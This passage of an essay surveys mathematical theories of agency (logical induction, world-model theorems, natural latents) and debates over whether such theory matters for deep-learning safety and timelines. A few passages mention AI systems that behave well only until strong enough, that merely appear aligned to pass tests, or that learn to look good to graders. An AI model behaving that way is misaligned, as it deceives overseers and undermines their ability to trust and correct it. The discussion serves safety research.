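The paper also describes limits. Some of the 17 properties are incompatible, so no reasoner can have them all. No program can calculate how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of a provable statement. If one could, anyone could find out whether a statement has a proof by waiting that long and checking the price, and no general method can do that.

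The theory lacks a target for practice. Exploitation means unlimited profit over unlimited time, so the prices on any finite number of days don't affect whether a reasoner meets the standard. A reasoner could post nonsensical prices for a million years and still be a logical inductor. Engineers therefore can't use the standard to measure how well a real system reasons. A logical inductor also doesn't choose what to think about, make decisions or have goals. *Logical Induction* states that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use", and a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), offers them as a "partial solution".

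In 2018 Nate Soares and other MIRI staff wrote that machine learning researchers do not use logical induction, a theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, and are "not supposed to". They valued it because a few years earlier nobody could write down any such theory, even in principle. Logical induction is therefore more like Shannon's chess procedure than his channel capacity. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that it would eventually be useful in the way Solomonoff induction has been. Solomonoff's basic method of consulting many predictors, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is common in statistics and machine learning.

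### What a capable agent must know

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a well-known theorem claiming that anything able to control a system must, in some sense, be a model of it. Their proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller must respond to each state in a fixed way, so even a controller that did the same thing in every state would count as a "model". In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues criticised this result and proved a more convincing one.

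Their environment has a finite number of states, and its rules never change. The agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is either a series of sub-goals, such as fetching a part and then fitting it, or a choice between several such series. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest series. On every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, so δ is the largest fraction by which it may fall short. It doesn't matter how the agent was built or trained.

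Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an outcome with probability 0.5 and an agent with a 10% failure rate, the error is at most about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Agents that can handle longer tasks must therefore have more accurate information about the world, even if they fail often.

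The proof uses questions with two possible answers. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup on 70% of attempts, and an observer wants to learn this figure. She offers the robot a choice of goals: in 100 attempts, succeed either more than k times or at most k times. The robot's first action shows which goal it has chosen. A capable robot chooses the first goal when k is small and the second when k is large. It switches when k is around 70, so the observer can estimate the success rate from the switching point. Near that point, the robot is almost equally likely to achieve either goal, so an imperfect robot can pick the wrong one and still do nearly as well, which limits the accuracy of the estimate.

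Richens and colleagues tried a version of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave agents increasing amounts of training data, which let them handle deeper goals, and the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked because the agents did well on average.

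The theorem also implies a limit. If an agent's choices don't determine the probability of some fifty-fifty outcome to within 0.1, then on at least one goal of depth 101 or less, the agent must succeed less than half as often as the best possible agent. Like Shannon's converse, this applies to every possible design. But Shannon's two proofs give the same number, whereas this theorem doesn't establish how accurate a model has to be to suffice. Depth also matters, because an agent that cares only about the next step can be perfect without any model. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices need not reveal anything about the environment.

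The theorem's guarantee is weak for rare events, which matter for safety. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, the error bound at a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10% is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. The theorem therefore allows a capable agent to know nothing about one-in-a-thousand accidents. It also shows only that the agent's choices contain the information in the model, not that the agent plans with it. The original version covers only fully observable environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses this restriction.

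Richens and colleagues suggest extracting such models from capable AI systems and using them to check whether plans are safe. That would be valuable, but their small test environment already has 2,000 possible transitions, and they leave methods for larger ones to future work. The observer must also know the agent's goal to interpret its choices. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, illustrates why this matters with a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. With a friendly goal but a bad map, the drone might set the pizza down in traffic. The theorem could help someone check the map, but alignment also requires discovering the goal.

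### When two observers share a concept

The diamond maker's programmer needs "diamond" to keep its meaning when the machine adopts a better theory of physics. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one observer can be certain that a concept will translate into another observer's terms. A latent is a hidden variable that someone uses to explain what they observe, as a physicist uses temperature to explain the behaviour of a gas.

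Suppose someone draws a coin from a bag in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half land heads 10% of the time. Alice and Bob watch 100 flips, and later another 100 flips of the same coin. Alice explains the results by the type of coin, and her concept satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation.** For someone who knows the type, the first batch of flips gives no further information about the second.
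- **Redundancy.** Either batch alone reveals the type. The chance that half or more of a batch goes against the coin's tendency is less than 1 in 10^20.

A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions. Bob can explain the flips with any variable that satisfies mediation, as long as he makes the same predictions as Alice. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can work out her variable from any such variable of Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

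The proof is short. Bob's variable must contain everything the two batches have in common, or the batches would still be correlated for someone who knew it. Alice can read the type of coin from either batch, so the type is something the batches have in common, and Bob's variable must determine it. In the other direction, Bob could use a complete record of either batch as his variable, since both records satisfy mediation. To guarantee that Bob's variable determines Alice's whichever record he uses, Alice must be able to read hers from either batch, which is the redundancy condition.

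The conditions rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. If Bob's variable satisfies mediation exactly, the uncertainty left after translation is at most twice the redundancy error. Their example is a coin flipped in two batches of 1,000, with a bias equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The redundant variable is whether most of the first batch landed heads. Someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this on average, nearly all of it from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

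This shows that the bias nearly determines the majority, but not that the bias is a natural latent. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, but it can't be determined exactly from 1,000 flips. Rounding it to the nearest tenth would make it easier to estimate from a single batch. But given only the rounded figure, the first batch would still provide information about the second, since 460 heads in one would suggest fewer than 500 in the other. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that the bias of a die is approximately natural over two batches of 500 rolls. The division into batches matters because a single flip or roll reveals very little about the bias, and because the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide their observations in the same way.

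Two observations have an exact natural latent only if they share some feature that always matches and are otherwise independent, so some observations have none. A gas comes close, because any moderately large part of it reveals the temperature, and distant parts have little else in common. Wentworth had approached this idea earlier in *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the children's game of passing on a whispered message. After many steps, the only information left is what each step preserves almost perfectly. For gas in a closed box, this includes its energy and the number of molecules. One reader found the mathematics close to a tautology, since half of it amounted to the fact that nobody can keep losing information forever. The result about natural latents is harder to dismiss, because it identifies which concepts are safe to translate and proves that no others are.

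This result is the closest of the three to Shannon's in form, because its quantities are measured in bits and its proofs of what is and isn't possible meet exactly. But it is much further from being useful. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two observers would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. Someone studying a neural network would have to do the same with patterns of numbers instead of words. The machine's own concepts must also satisfy mediation, which can't be assumed. The theorem also doesn't show that the things people care about are natural latents. Any part of a gas reveals its temperature, but it is much less clear that an observer could tell from each of two separate parts of a scene whether someone had consented to something.

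### Papers that claim Shannon's role

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, echo the title of Shannon's 1948 paper and define a quantity that they call bi-predictability. Let S be the agent's state, A its action and S′ the state that follows. Then

P = I(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

P is the mutual information between what the agent knew and did and what happened next, divided by the total entropy. In a non-quantum system without actions, P can't exceed ½. For example, if the first state is a fair coin toss and the next state always matches it, the mutual information is 1 bit and the total entropy is 2 bits, so P is ½. Hafez and colleagues say that P can reach 1 in quantum systems.

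The limit of ½ is real, but it comes from the choice of denominator. Outside quantum physics, mutual information is never larger than either of the two entropies, so dividing it by their sum can't give more than ½. Dividing by the smaller entropy would put the limit at 1. Shannon's limit, by contrast, was a discovery about what every possible code can do. Hafez and colleagues also say that agents give up some predictability in exchange for the ability to act, so nobody has a reason to build a system that reaches P = ½.

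They measured P at about 0.48 for a simulated double pendulum, which takes no actions, and 0.33 for a trained agent controlling a simulated running robot. They interpret the lower figure as a sign of agency, but there may be a simpler explanation. If S, A and S′ all have the same entropy, the mutual information can't exceed one of the three equal terms in the denominator, so P can't exceed ⅓. The 0.33 may therefore depend as much on how the researchers encoded the variables as on anything about agents.

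Their definition of agency has three conditions. The state must not fully determine the action, the action must affect what happens next, and predicting forwards and inferring backwards must not be equally uncertain. None of these requires a goal. A roulette wheel that opens one of four doors, two leading to one room and two to another, would be an agent, because its choice is random, the choice affects which room is open, and the open room doesn't reveal which door was used. An agent that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, like those in the theorem of Richens and colleagues, fails the first condition if the state S includes everything its choice depends on.

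Bi-predictability is more convincing as a way to detect disturbances than as a definition of agency. In 168 trials, Hafez and colleagues disturbed the robot or its surroundings, for instance by changing gravity or adding noise to its observations. Monitoring P and related quantities detected 89% of the disturbances, against 44% for monitoring the agent's reward, and typically detected them about four times sooner. Engineers could use this method without accepting the definition.

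Qian's *A Mathematical Theory of Value* derives a logarithmic measure of value from an axiom of scale invariance. It also contains what Qian calls a "coding theorem", which applies to an agent that reinvests its gains. A source of information can raise the agent's rate of growth by at most the mutual information between the source and the world.

The simplest case is a gambler betting on repeated races between two equally good horses, where a winning bet pays double the stake. A tipster picks the winner 89% of the time, which is equivalent to a channel with an 11% error rate, so each tip carries about 0.5 bits. The gambler's money grows fastest in the long run if she bets 89% of it on the tipped horse and 11% on the other, which multiplies it by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, per race. Overconfidence "dissipates" value, in Qian's terms. Betting 99% on the tipped horse roughly halves the exponent,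 and at 99.9% she loses money over time.

Qian's theorem has both halves of a Shannon-style theorem, but neither is new. John Kelly, a colleague of Shannon's at Bell Labs, published the gambling result in 1956, and Qian describes the theorem as "generalized Kelly". What Qian adds is applying it to any scarce resource and combining it with theories of prices and of changing goals. An early version also claimed a ceiling on the total growth of a group of agents, but an outside reviewer found that this was false. Two agents with separate budgets and the same perfect information can each reach the individual limit, so together they reach twice the supposed maximum.

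Qian tested the theorem on ten language models and three sets of classification problems. On problems not used for calibration, growth rose by 0.935 for each unit of mutual information, close to the predicted 1. But the two quantities are equal by definition for an agent with correctly calibrated beliefs, so the test mainly shows that calibration on one set of problems carried over to another.

The trouble for alignment is that this part of Qian's theory defines misalignment as the gap between an agent's beliefs and reality. An agent with accurate beliefs and a terrible goal would waste nothing and count as perfectly aligned. Qian treats goals separately, with a formula for how far a population's goals will settle from the intended ones. In tests, however, the capable models showed no variation in goals, which the formula requires, and Qian now presents the formula only as mathematics.

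*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) offers another definition. It starts from the intuition that an entity isn't an agent if a short formula can describe its behaviour, and adds a second test based on living things, which must keep themselves within a narrow range of states. The roulette wheel would pass the first test because its choices are unpredictable, but fail the second because it has no state to maintain, so even researchers with similar aims have not agreed on what they are measuring.

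### The results side by side

None of these results shows how to identify an unfamiliar system's goal. Logical induction concerns beliefs, and natural latents concern concepts. Richens and colleagues supply the goals themselves, Qian takes them as given, and Hafez and colleagues leave them out. In September 2026, *Math for AI safety* was still asking mathematicians to define "goal" and "belief" precisely enough that both could be measured in an AI system. The table therefore compares theorems about parts of agency with a theory that covered the central problem of its field.

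| Result | Defined quantity | Proof of what is achievable | Proof of what is not | Target for practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's channel capacity | Bits per use of the channel | Reliable codes exist at every rate below capacity | No code is reliable above capacity | Yes, the distance from capacity |
| Logical induction (Garrabrant and colleagues) | No, a standard that a reasoner either meets or fails | A computable reasoner meets it | No program can calculate how long learning will take | No, since no finite record can show success or failure |
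| World-model theorem (Richens and colleagues) | Goal depth, failure rate and model error | An observer can recover a model from the agent's choices | No agent can handle deep goals without accurate information | Only in small, simple environments so far |
| Natural latents (Wentworth and Lorell) | Errors in mediation and redundancy, in bits | Natural concepts always translate | No other concept is certain to translate | In principle, but finding the concepts is unsolved |
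| Bi-predictability (Hafez and colleagues) | Shared information as a fraction of total entropy | Simple systems without actions reach ½ | No non-quantum system exceeds ½, because of the denominator | Useful as an alarm, but higher is not always better |
| Theory of value (Qian) | Growth rate of a reinvested resource | Betting in line with the evidence reaches the limit | No strategy grows faster, as in Kelly's result | Yes for using information, no for having the right goal |

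## The objection from deep learning

Developers built today's leading AI systems without a theory of agency, and critics of agent foundations raise two objections based on this. The weak objection is that capable AI did not need such a theory, just as the telephone industry did not need Shannon's. The strong objection is that the theory would have nothing to apply to. A programmer who writes a chess program gives it a record of the position, a search procedure and a way of scoring results, so a theorem about search applies to an identifiable part of the program. Gradient descent produces billions of numbers, and no programmer wrote a goal or a world model into them. A theory of agency might still make AI safer if only the weak objection is right, but not if the strong one is.

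### Cannell and Soares

Jacob Cannell, who expected general AI to resemble the brain, argued with Nate Soares about this in 2015 in the comments on *MIRI's Approach*. He described machine learning as a field of approximations and compared it with computer graphics. A program that draws realistic scenes follows a few simple principles but also contains many special cases. The trade-offs between computation and accuracy are too complicated to analyse, so people test a new technique against the old one instead of trying to prove that it is better.

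Cannell wanted to treat safety the same way. Developers could test a population of perhaps a hundred childlike AIs long before any became superintelligent, and keep the safest designs as the population grew. He doubted that strong guarantees were possible, and asked whether anyone could guarantee the safety of future human populations. He also suspected that assuming unlimited computing power was misleading. A planner with that much power, he thought, would look so far ahead that its model of the future would become too complicated for anyone to say, except with great difficulty, what it should value there. Children start with a small model of the world and simple wants, and both grow together.

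Soares replied that he did not expect exact solutions either, and would be astonished if the answer avoided statistics. But he thought the builders of expert systems in the 1970s could have defended their work in the same way. Expert systems reasoned from databases of hand-written rules, with improvised ways of handling uncertainty. MYCIN, for example, diagnosed blood infections and gave each conclusion a certainty of up to 1. If two rules each supported a conclusion with certainty 0.6, it combined them as 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. That is reasonable if the rules rely on separate evidence, but if both reflect the same fact, the formula counts that fact twice. Judea Pearl's graphical models show which pieces of evidence share a source, so that probability theory can combine them correctly. Soares thought AI was still missing other tools as important as these.

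He imagined meeting a programmer from the future who could build general AI, and asking how the AI forms a model of the world at several levels, from everyday objects down to particles. He strongly expected the programmer to show him a method and explain why it works, perhaps by walking him through how the system discovers general relativity. He wondered whether Cannell instead expected the programmer to answer, "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time".

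Cannell answered that graphical models had quickly replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis. Hand-written systems had continued to dominate robotics, computer vision, speech recognition and games for decades, until neural networks displaced them almost everywhere. A trained network is more complex than the system it replaces, but training generates the complexity, so the code developers write is much simpler. Cannell's programmer from the future would also describe neural networks, but with "pretty detailed knowledge" of what each circuit was doing.

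Another commenter thought this missed the danger, because safety depends on the solutions that training finds, and researchers understood their training methods fairly well but not those solutions. Experiments might not help, since a system could behave well only until it was strong enough that it no longer had to.

### The exchange after eleven years

Trained systems can now do far more than either man was discussing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that they doubled about every 3.6 months on METR's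 largely software tasks. On coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anything from about 12 to 62 hours, and even 12 hours is longer than a working day.

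Cannell was right about how people would build capable AI. Developers built it with large networks, approximations and experiments, without first needing a tool comparable to Pearl's. A third participant in the 2015 discussion wrote that nobody sincerely believed superintelligent AI made from deep neural networks was just around the corner. Ten years later, a reader replied that the remark was now deeply ironic.

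Cannell was wrong about how well people would understand the result. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) is optimistic about theory, but it describes present understanding as primitive and says that developers still find their training methods largely by trial and error. This is the answer Soares hoped not to hear from the programmer from the future.

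Soares can fairly say that some of this progress doesn't count against him. A footnote in *MIRI's Approach* describes deep learning as a powerful tool for problems people already know how to solve by brute force. Language models fit that description because they learn from scores, first for predicting the next word and later for giving responses that people or automatic tests approve of, but the diamond maker has no reliable score to learn from.

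But Soares also thought that anyone who couldn't yet write a program for a Jupiter-sized computer probably wasn't ready to design a practical program. A language model can discuss carbon as a material, as atoms, and as protons and electrons, and can usually move between these descriptions correctly. So training produced something like the multi-level model of the world that Soares wanted, though nobody had worked out an algorithm for it. Developers still don't know how to reliably find the concept "carbon" inside such a network and make carbon the network's goal.

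### MIRI's alternative to gradient descent

In 2017 MIRI began looking for a different way to build AI. Nate Soares and other MIRI staff explained the programme in 2018, and their reasoning agreed with much of the strong form of the objection. They expected an advanced system built on principles like those of systems at the time to be too opaque to align in practice. They therefore wanted new foundations for optimisation, designed from the start to be transparent, as an alternative to gradient descent. The new method had to apply as broadly as gradient descent, but it did not have to be as fast or as easy to use.

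Unlike the earlier work on theorems, this programme involved writing software to test the researchers' intuitions, so MIRI could use engineers as well as an unusual kind of mathematician. The researchers wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. They admitted that their algorithms would not be classifying images any time soon and that the evidence of progress so far was mostly abstract argument, but none of them expected the research to end soon.

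Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed". Soares meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. Progress had also been too slow, given how soon he thought general AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others looked for new approaches.

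MIRI kept the technical details private, so outsiders can't tell which of Soares's three explanations is right. One small group's failure over about four years is weak evidence that no transparent alternative exists. But it means a developer who wants designed parts still has nothing to use in place of a trained network.

The mathematical work on agents continued separately. MIRI singled out two results from 2020. In Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one chooses to divide up a situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism describes how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses under consideration. Both address ways in which AIXI is unrealistic, but neither was meant to replace gradient descent.

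In 2024 MIRI made policy and communications a higher priority than research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that existing methods could produce a world-destroying AI with few or no further advances. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers estimated how long general AI would take to arrive, and the median was nine years. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected.

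MIRI kept a research programme, but its main hope was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Soares and Yudkowsky went further and thought people should not attempt alignment at their current level of ability. They wanted researchers to find ways of enhancing human intelligence first, then leave alignment to the enhanced people. One colleague disagreed, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best in the longer term and that it should hire more people to do experiments. MIRI no longer expected to have enough time, but it had not concluded that there was no theory of agency to find.

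### Understanding as a safety measure

Nate Soares and other MIRI staff had already conceded the weak form of the objection in 2018, when they accepted that people could reach general AI by trial and error. They found this worrying because developers might still be unable to choose what the system aims at. On this view, the success of deep learning makes a theory more urgent.

This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the success of deep learning that safety needs no theory. Trial and error works well for capability because failures are usually visible, as when a program crashes or a proof contains a mistake. But a system that only appears to share its makers' goals passes the same tests as one that does. The answer depends on experiments being unable to tell the two apart, however, and interpretability researchers are trying to change that by examining what happens inside networks.

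A safety theory could resemble interval arithmetic, a method for tracking errors in calculations. The method produces a lower and an upper bound on the true answer instead of a single number. American Scientist's *A Lucid Interval* explains that it does not directly make a calculation more accurate.

In 1991 an American Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second. It couldn't store 0.1 exactly in binary, so it used a number about a ten-millionth too small. After 100 hours it had counted 3.6 million tenths, and its clock was off by about a third of a second. With interval arithmetic, the programmers would have represented a tenth of a second as a range from 0.0999999 to 0.1, and the computer would have given the time as between 359,999.64 and 360,000 seconds. The clock would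 have been no more accurate, but anyone could have seen that it was too uncertain for tracking a fast missile.

By analogy, a theory of agency might be worth having even if it did not improve capability, because developers could use it to tell when they can't rely on a system. The weak form of the objection would then be true but irrelevant. Neural networks seem suited to such a theory, since people know every operation the networks perform.

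The analogy also suggests how a safety theory could fail. Interval arithmetic does not track how numbers are related. If x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but the simplest version of the method gives a range from −1 to 1, because it treats the two x's as if they could differ. These errors can compound across layers. Suppose each layer of a network takes two numbers and passes on their sum and difference. After two layers, the original numbers return, doubled, but the calculated ranges are twice as wide as they should be. After 20 layers, they are about a thousand times too wide, so the bounds are correct but useless. More sophisticated methods track some of the relationships but require more computation.

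In the Patriot's case, engineers also knew they wanted to bound the clock's error. A safety theory would need an equally definite measure of how far a system's goal is from the intended one, and no theorem about agents has provided such a measure.

### Theorems that apply to trained systems

The usual reply to the strong form of the objection is that some theorems assume only that a system is competent. For instance, the world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that a system that performs well enough must contain certain information, wherever that information is stored, so it doesn't matter that the system has no designed parts.

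Yudkowsky defends abstract theories of this kind by distinguishing them from physics. In a written discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky from late 2021, a colleague quotes Yudkowsky telling Richard Ngo that probability theory is a different kind of idea from Newton's theory of gravity. Newton's theory made predictions that observation could have refuted, and it eventually led astronomers to Neptune. Probability theory is more like calculus, and nobody expects calculus to predict the planets by itself. The right question is whether a particular thing behaves closely enough to the abstraction for the mathematics to apply.

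Ngo accepted the distinction for calculus, whose application to mechanics is completely clear. But he didn't think Yudkowsky's abstraction, a "consequentialist" that chooses plans for their outcomes, was well defined outside very special cases. He compared it to the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which can seem to explain events after they happen. He wanted surprising predictions mainly to tell a clear concept from an evocative metaphor. His complaint is strongest against informal arguments about agents, and weaker against the theorem by Richens and colleagues, who state exactly what they assume.

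Rohin Shah and Yudkowsky's main disagreements included whether trained systems come to resemble the abstraction. Yudkowsky thinks that plans with very large effects require a system to forecast consequences, notice obstacles and look for ways around them. He expects that developers will eventually select a system that reasons in this general way, because they keep selecting systems that do more impressive things. In 2021 he saw deep learning systems as long lists of shallow rules of thumb, which he didn't expect to be enough for such plans. Shah agreed that this general kind of reasoning is what makes AI dangerous, but he expected the rules of thumb to become less shallow gradually.

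If Yudkowsky is right, training will eventually create the parts that nobody designed, and theorems about planners will apply to them. On Shah's view, the theorems may apply only roughly for a long time, and researchers will have to measure how roughly. METR's results don't show which view is right. A model that completes a 27-hour task must deal with many obstacles, so it does something very like planning. But it could do this with one general procedure or with a huge number of well-chosen habits, and these might fail in different ways in a new situation.

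### A theory of training

Developers design the training process, though not what comes out of it, and they can record every number at every step. Simon and colleagues argue that a mathematical theory of this process is already forming. They call it "learning mechanics" and hope it will relate to interpretability as physics relates to biology. They also expect it to help with safety, since it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

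One of their best examples is the "edge of stability". Gradient descent tries to reduce the loss, a number that measures the network's errors. At each step it changes every parameter by the slope of the loss multiplied by a fixed learning rate. Suppose there is one parameter, x, and the loss is ½ax², a valley with its lowest point at 0. The number a is the curvature, which is high if the valley is narrow. The slope is ax, so with a learning rate η each step replaces x with

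x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5. Starting from 8, x goes to −4, 2 and −1, and soon settles near 0. With a curvature of 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5, so x goes to −12, 18 and −27, overshooting the bottom by more each time. x moves away from the bottom like this whenever the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 20 here.

A real network has a different curvature in each of a vast number of directions, and researchers call the largest one its sharpness. Jeremy Cohen and others trained three kinds of network on small photographs, using all the training data at every step. The sharpness rose to about 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value while the network continued to learn, although one might expect training to go out of control unless the sharpness stayed well below 2/η. At a different learning rate, the sharpness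 levelled off at the corresponding value.

Alex Damian and others later explained why training doesn't diverge. A simplified version has two parameters, x and y, and a loss of ½yx², so y is the curvature in x. The slope in the y direction is ½x², so gradient descent reduces y at every step, and reduces it faster when x swings widely. Suppose the learning rate η is 0.1, x starts at 1, and y starts at 21, just above the limit of 2/η = 20. The swings in x grow to about 1.8 over ten steps, by which time y has fallen below 20 and the swings begin to shrink. In a real network, training also tends to push the sharpness up, so the two effects balance near 2/η.

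This is a precise prediction about something nobody designed, and experiments confirm it. It also matters somewhat in practice, because a larger learning rate leads training to flatter solutions, which can behave differently on new data. But the cleanest version of the prediction assumes that every training step uses all the data, whereas developers normally use a small random batch. Developers also cannot learn from sharpness what a system is trying to do.

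Under certain assumptions, researchers can exactly solve the equations of training for a deep linear network, a simplified network whose output is just a weighted sum of its inputs. Such a network learns the strongest patterns in the data first. A similar theory for realistic networks might predict whether a network learns the intended goal before a simpler substitute, such as looking good to the people who grade it, but nobody has such a theory yet. Simon and colleagues say that no framework can even reliably predict how quickly errors will fall as networks and datasets grow, although the measured curves are remarkably regular.

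Learning mechanics also differs from Shannon's theory in its aims. Its supporters prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to guarantees about the worst case, and they expect the theory to fail in unusual or specially constructed cases. This preference is sensible for engineers who want to train networks efficiently, but safety often depends on the unusual cases.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate from a network's parameters how often the network will do something catastrophic, even if no test has produced an example. Suppose a network fails only when two internal signals are both extreme, and each is extreme once in 10,000 inputs. If the signals are independent, both will be extreme about once in 100 million inputs. A million tests would probably turn up no failures, but an analyst who knew how the network combined the signals could calculate the risk from much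 less data. If the signals tend to occur together, though, the true risk could be as high as 1 in 10,000, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the analyst understands the relationship between them.

ARC would then train the network to reduce the estimated risk. This makes Goodhart's law a concern again, because training could produce a network whose risk the method underestimates. Someone must also define a catastrophic failure. Still, this kind of theory answers the strong form of the objection better than a theory of ideal agents does, because it is about the trained network itself.

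### Time

A correct theory could still arrive too late. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein expected their work to be useful whether smarter-than-human AI was ten years away or a hundred. Twelve years have passed since then, and AI now speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic told investors it might "imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when AI makes capabilities improve roughly twice as fast as they did at their fastest before AI contributed much to the work. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

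Her reading relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The one-year forecast is therefore very uncertain. But Alex Altair said in 2025 that his theory might take several more years, so there could be too little time to finish it even if the forecast is much too short.

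Some defenders of theory now share its critics' doubts about timing. Shah doubted years ago that a theory of agency would arrive soon enough to affect real systems, and Soares and Yudkowsky have since lost hope that alignment research will succeed in time. Shah would respond by working on the kind of AI that developers are building, while Soares and Yudkowsky want developers to stop building it.

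AI might also speed up the theory. Proofs suit current models well because a computer can check them. But the hardest part of developing a theory of agency so far has been choosing the definitions, which takes judgement, and models are weaker at that. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

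Yudkowsky thinks an AI able to do alignment research that makes a real difference would already be dangerous, whatever method it used. Shah is more hopeful, partly because people could have an AI propose plans without letting it carry them out. Such a plan could cause a disaster only if it were too complicated for the people following it to see where it led. Shah thinks there is a reasonable chance that AI could give decisive help before it can produce plans that complicated.

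## Recruiting mathematicians with the analogy

The argument ends with a call for mathematicians, and its supporters have spent more than a decade trying to recruit them. The comparison with Shannon and Turing is attractive because it presents agency as a field that nobody has founded yet. A newcomer to agent foundations meets open questions almost at once, whereas one in number theory may study for years before reaching a question that better mathematicians haven't already tried. The newcomer to agent foundations also needs no laboratory and might write the definition that everyone uses afterwards. Turing was only 24 when his paper on computable numbers came out, and Shannon was 32 when he published his theory of information in 1948.

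### Workshops at MIRI

MIRI moved from strategy to technical research at the start of 2013 and relied on research workshops to find people. That October, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser explained the plan to three sceptics, including Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is a transcript of the discussion.

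Yudkowsky wanted to gather people who could map out the theoretical problems in the way of safe AI. Some of Muehlhauser's reasons for recruiting mathematicians didn't depend on the theory succeeding. He thought technical problems attracted very clever people more easily than strategy did, and that academics took them more seriously. He wanted "literally the smartest people in the world" to work on the mathematics and then think about strategy, so he was bringing workshop participants into a reading group on a draft of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

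A workshop in November 2012 had already produced a result of the kind that interests logicians. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent formal language able to describe arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is false". Paul Christiano and others replaced truth with probability and showed that a system can describe its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but not exactly. By the time of the conversation, Christiano had presented a newer version at Harvard.

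Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He thought a general AI would be too complicated for formal proof alone, so safety would have to rely more on statistics. Yudkowsky didn't trust statistics gathered under one set of conditions to hold under another. A system that behaves well in 10,000 simulations can still fail in the real world, because the real world differs from the simulations. So whether mathematicians are the right recruits depends on what kind of evidence can show that an AI is safe, and we can learn little about that from Shannon's success with telephone lines.

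In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, which has changed little since 2015, Soares gave recruits two ways to get involved. They could attend a workshop, though places were few, or solve an open problem and post the solution on a forum. He told them the work looked much more like pure mathematics than software engineering, and his reading list began with set theory, computability, logic and probability.

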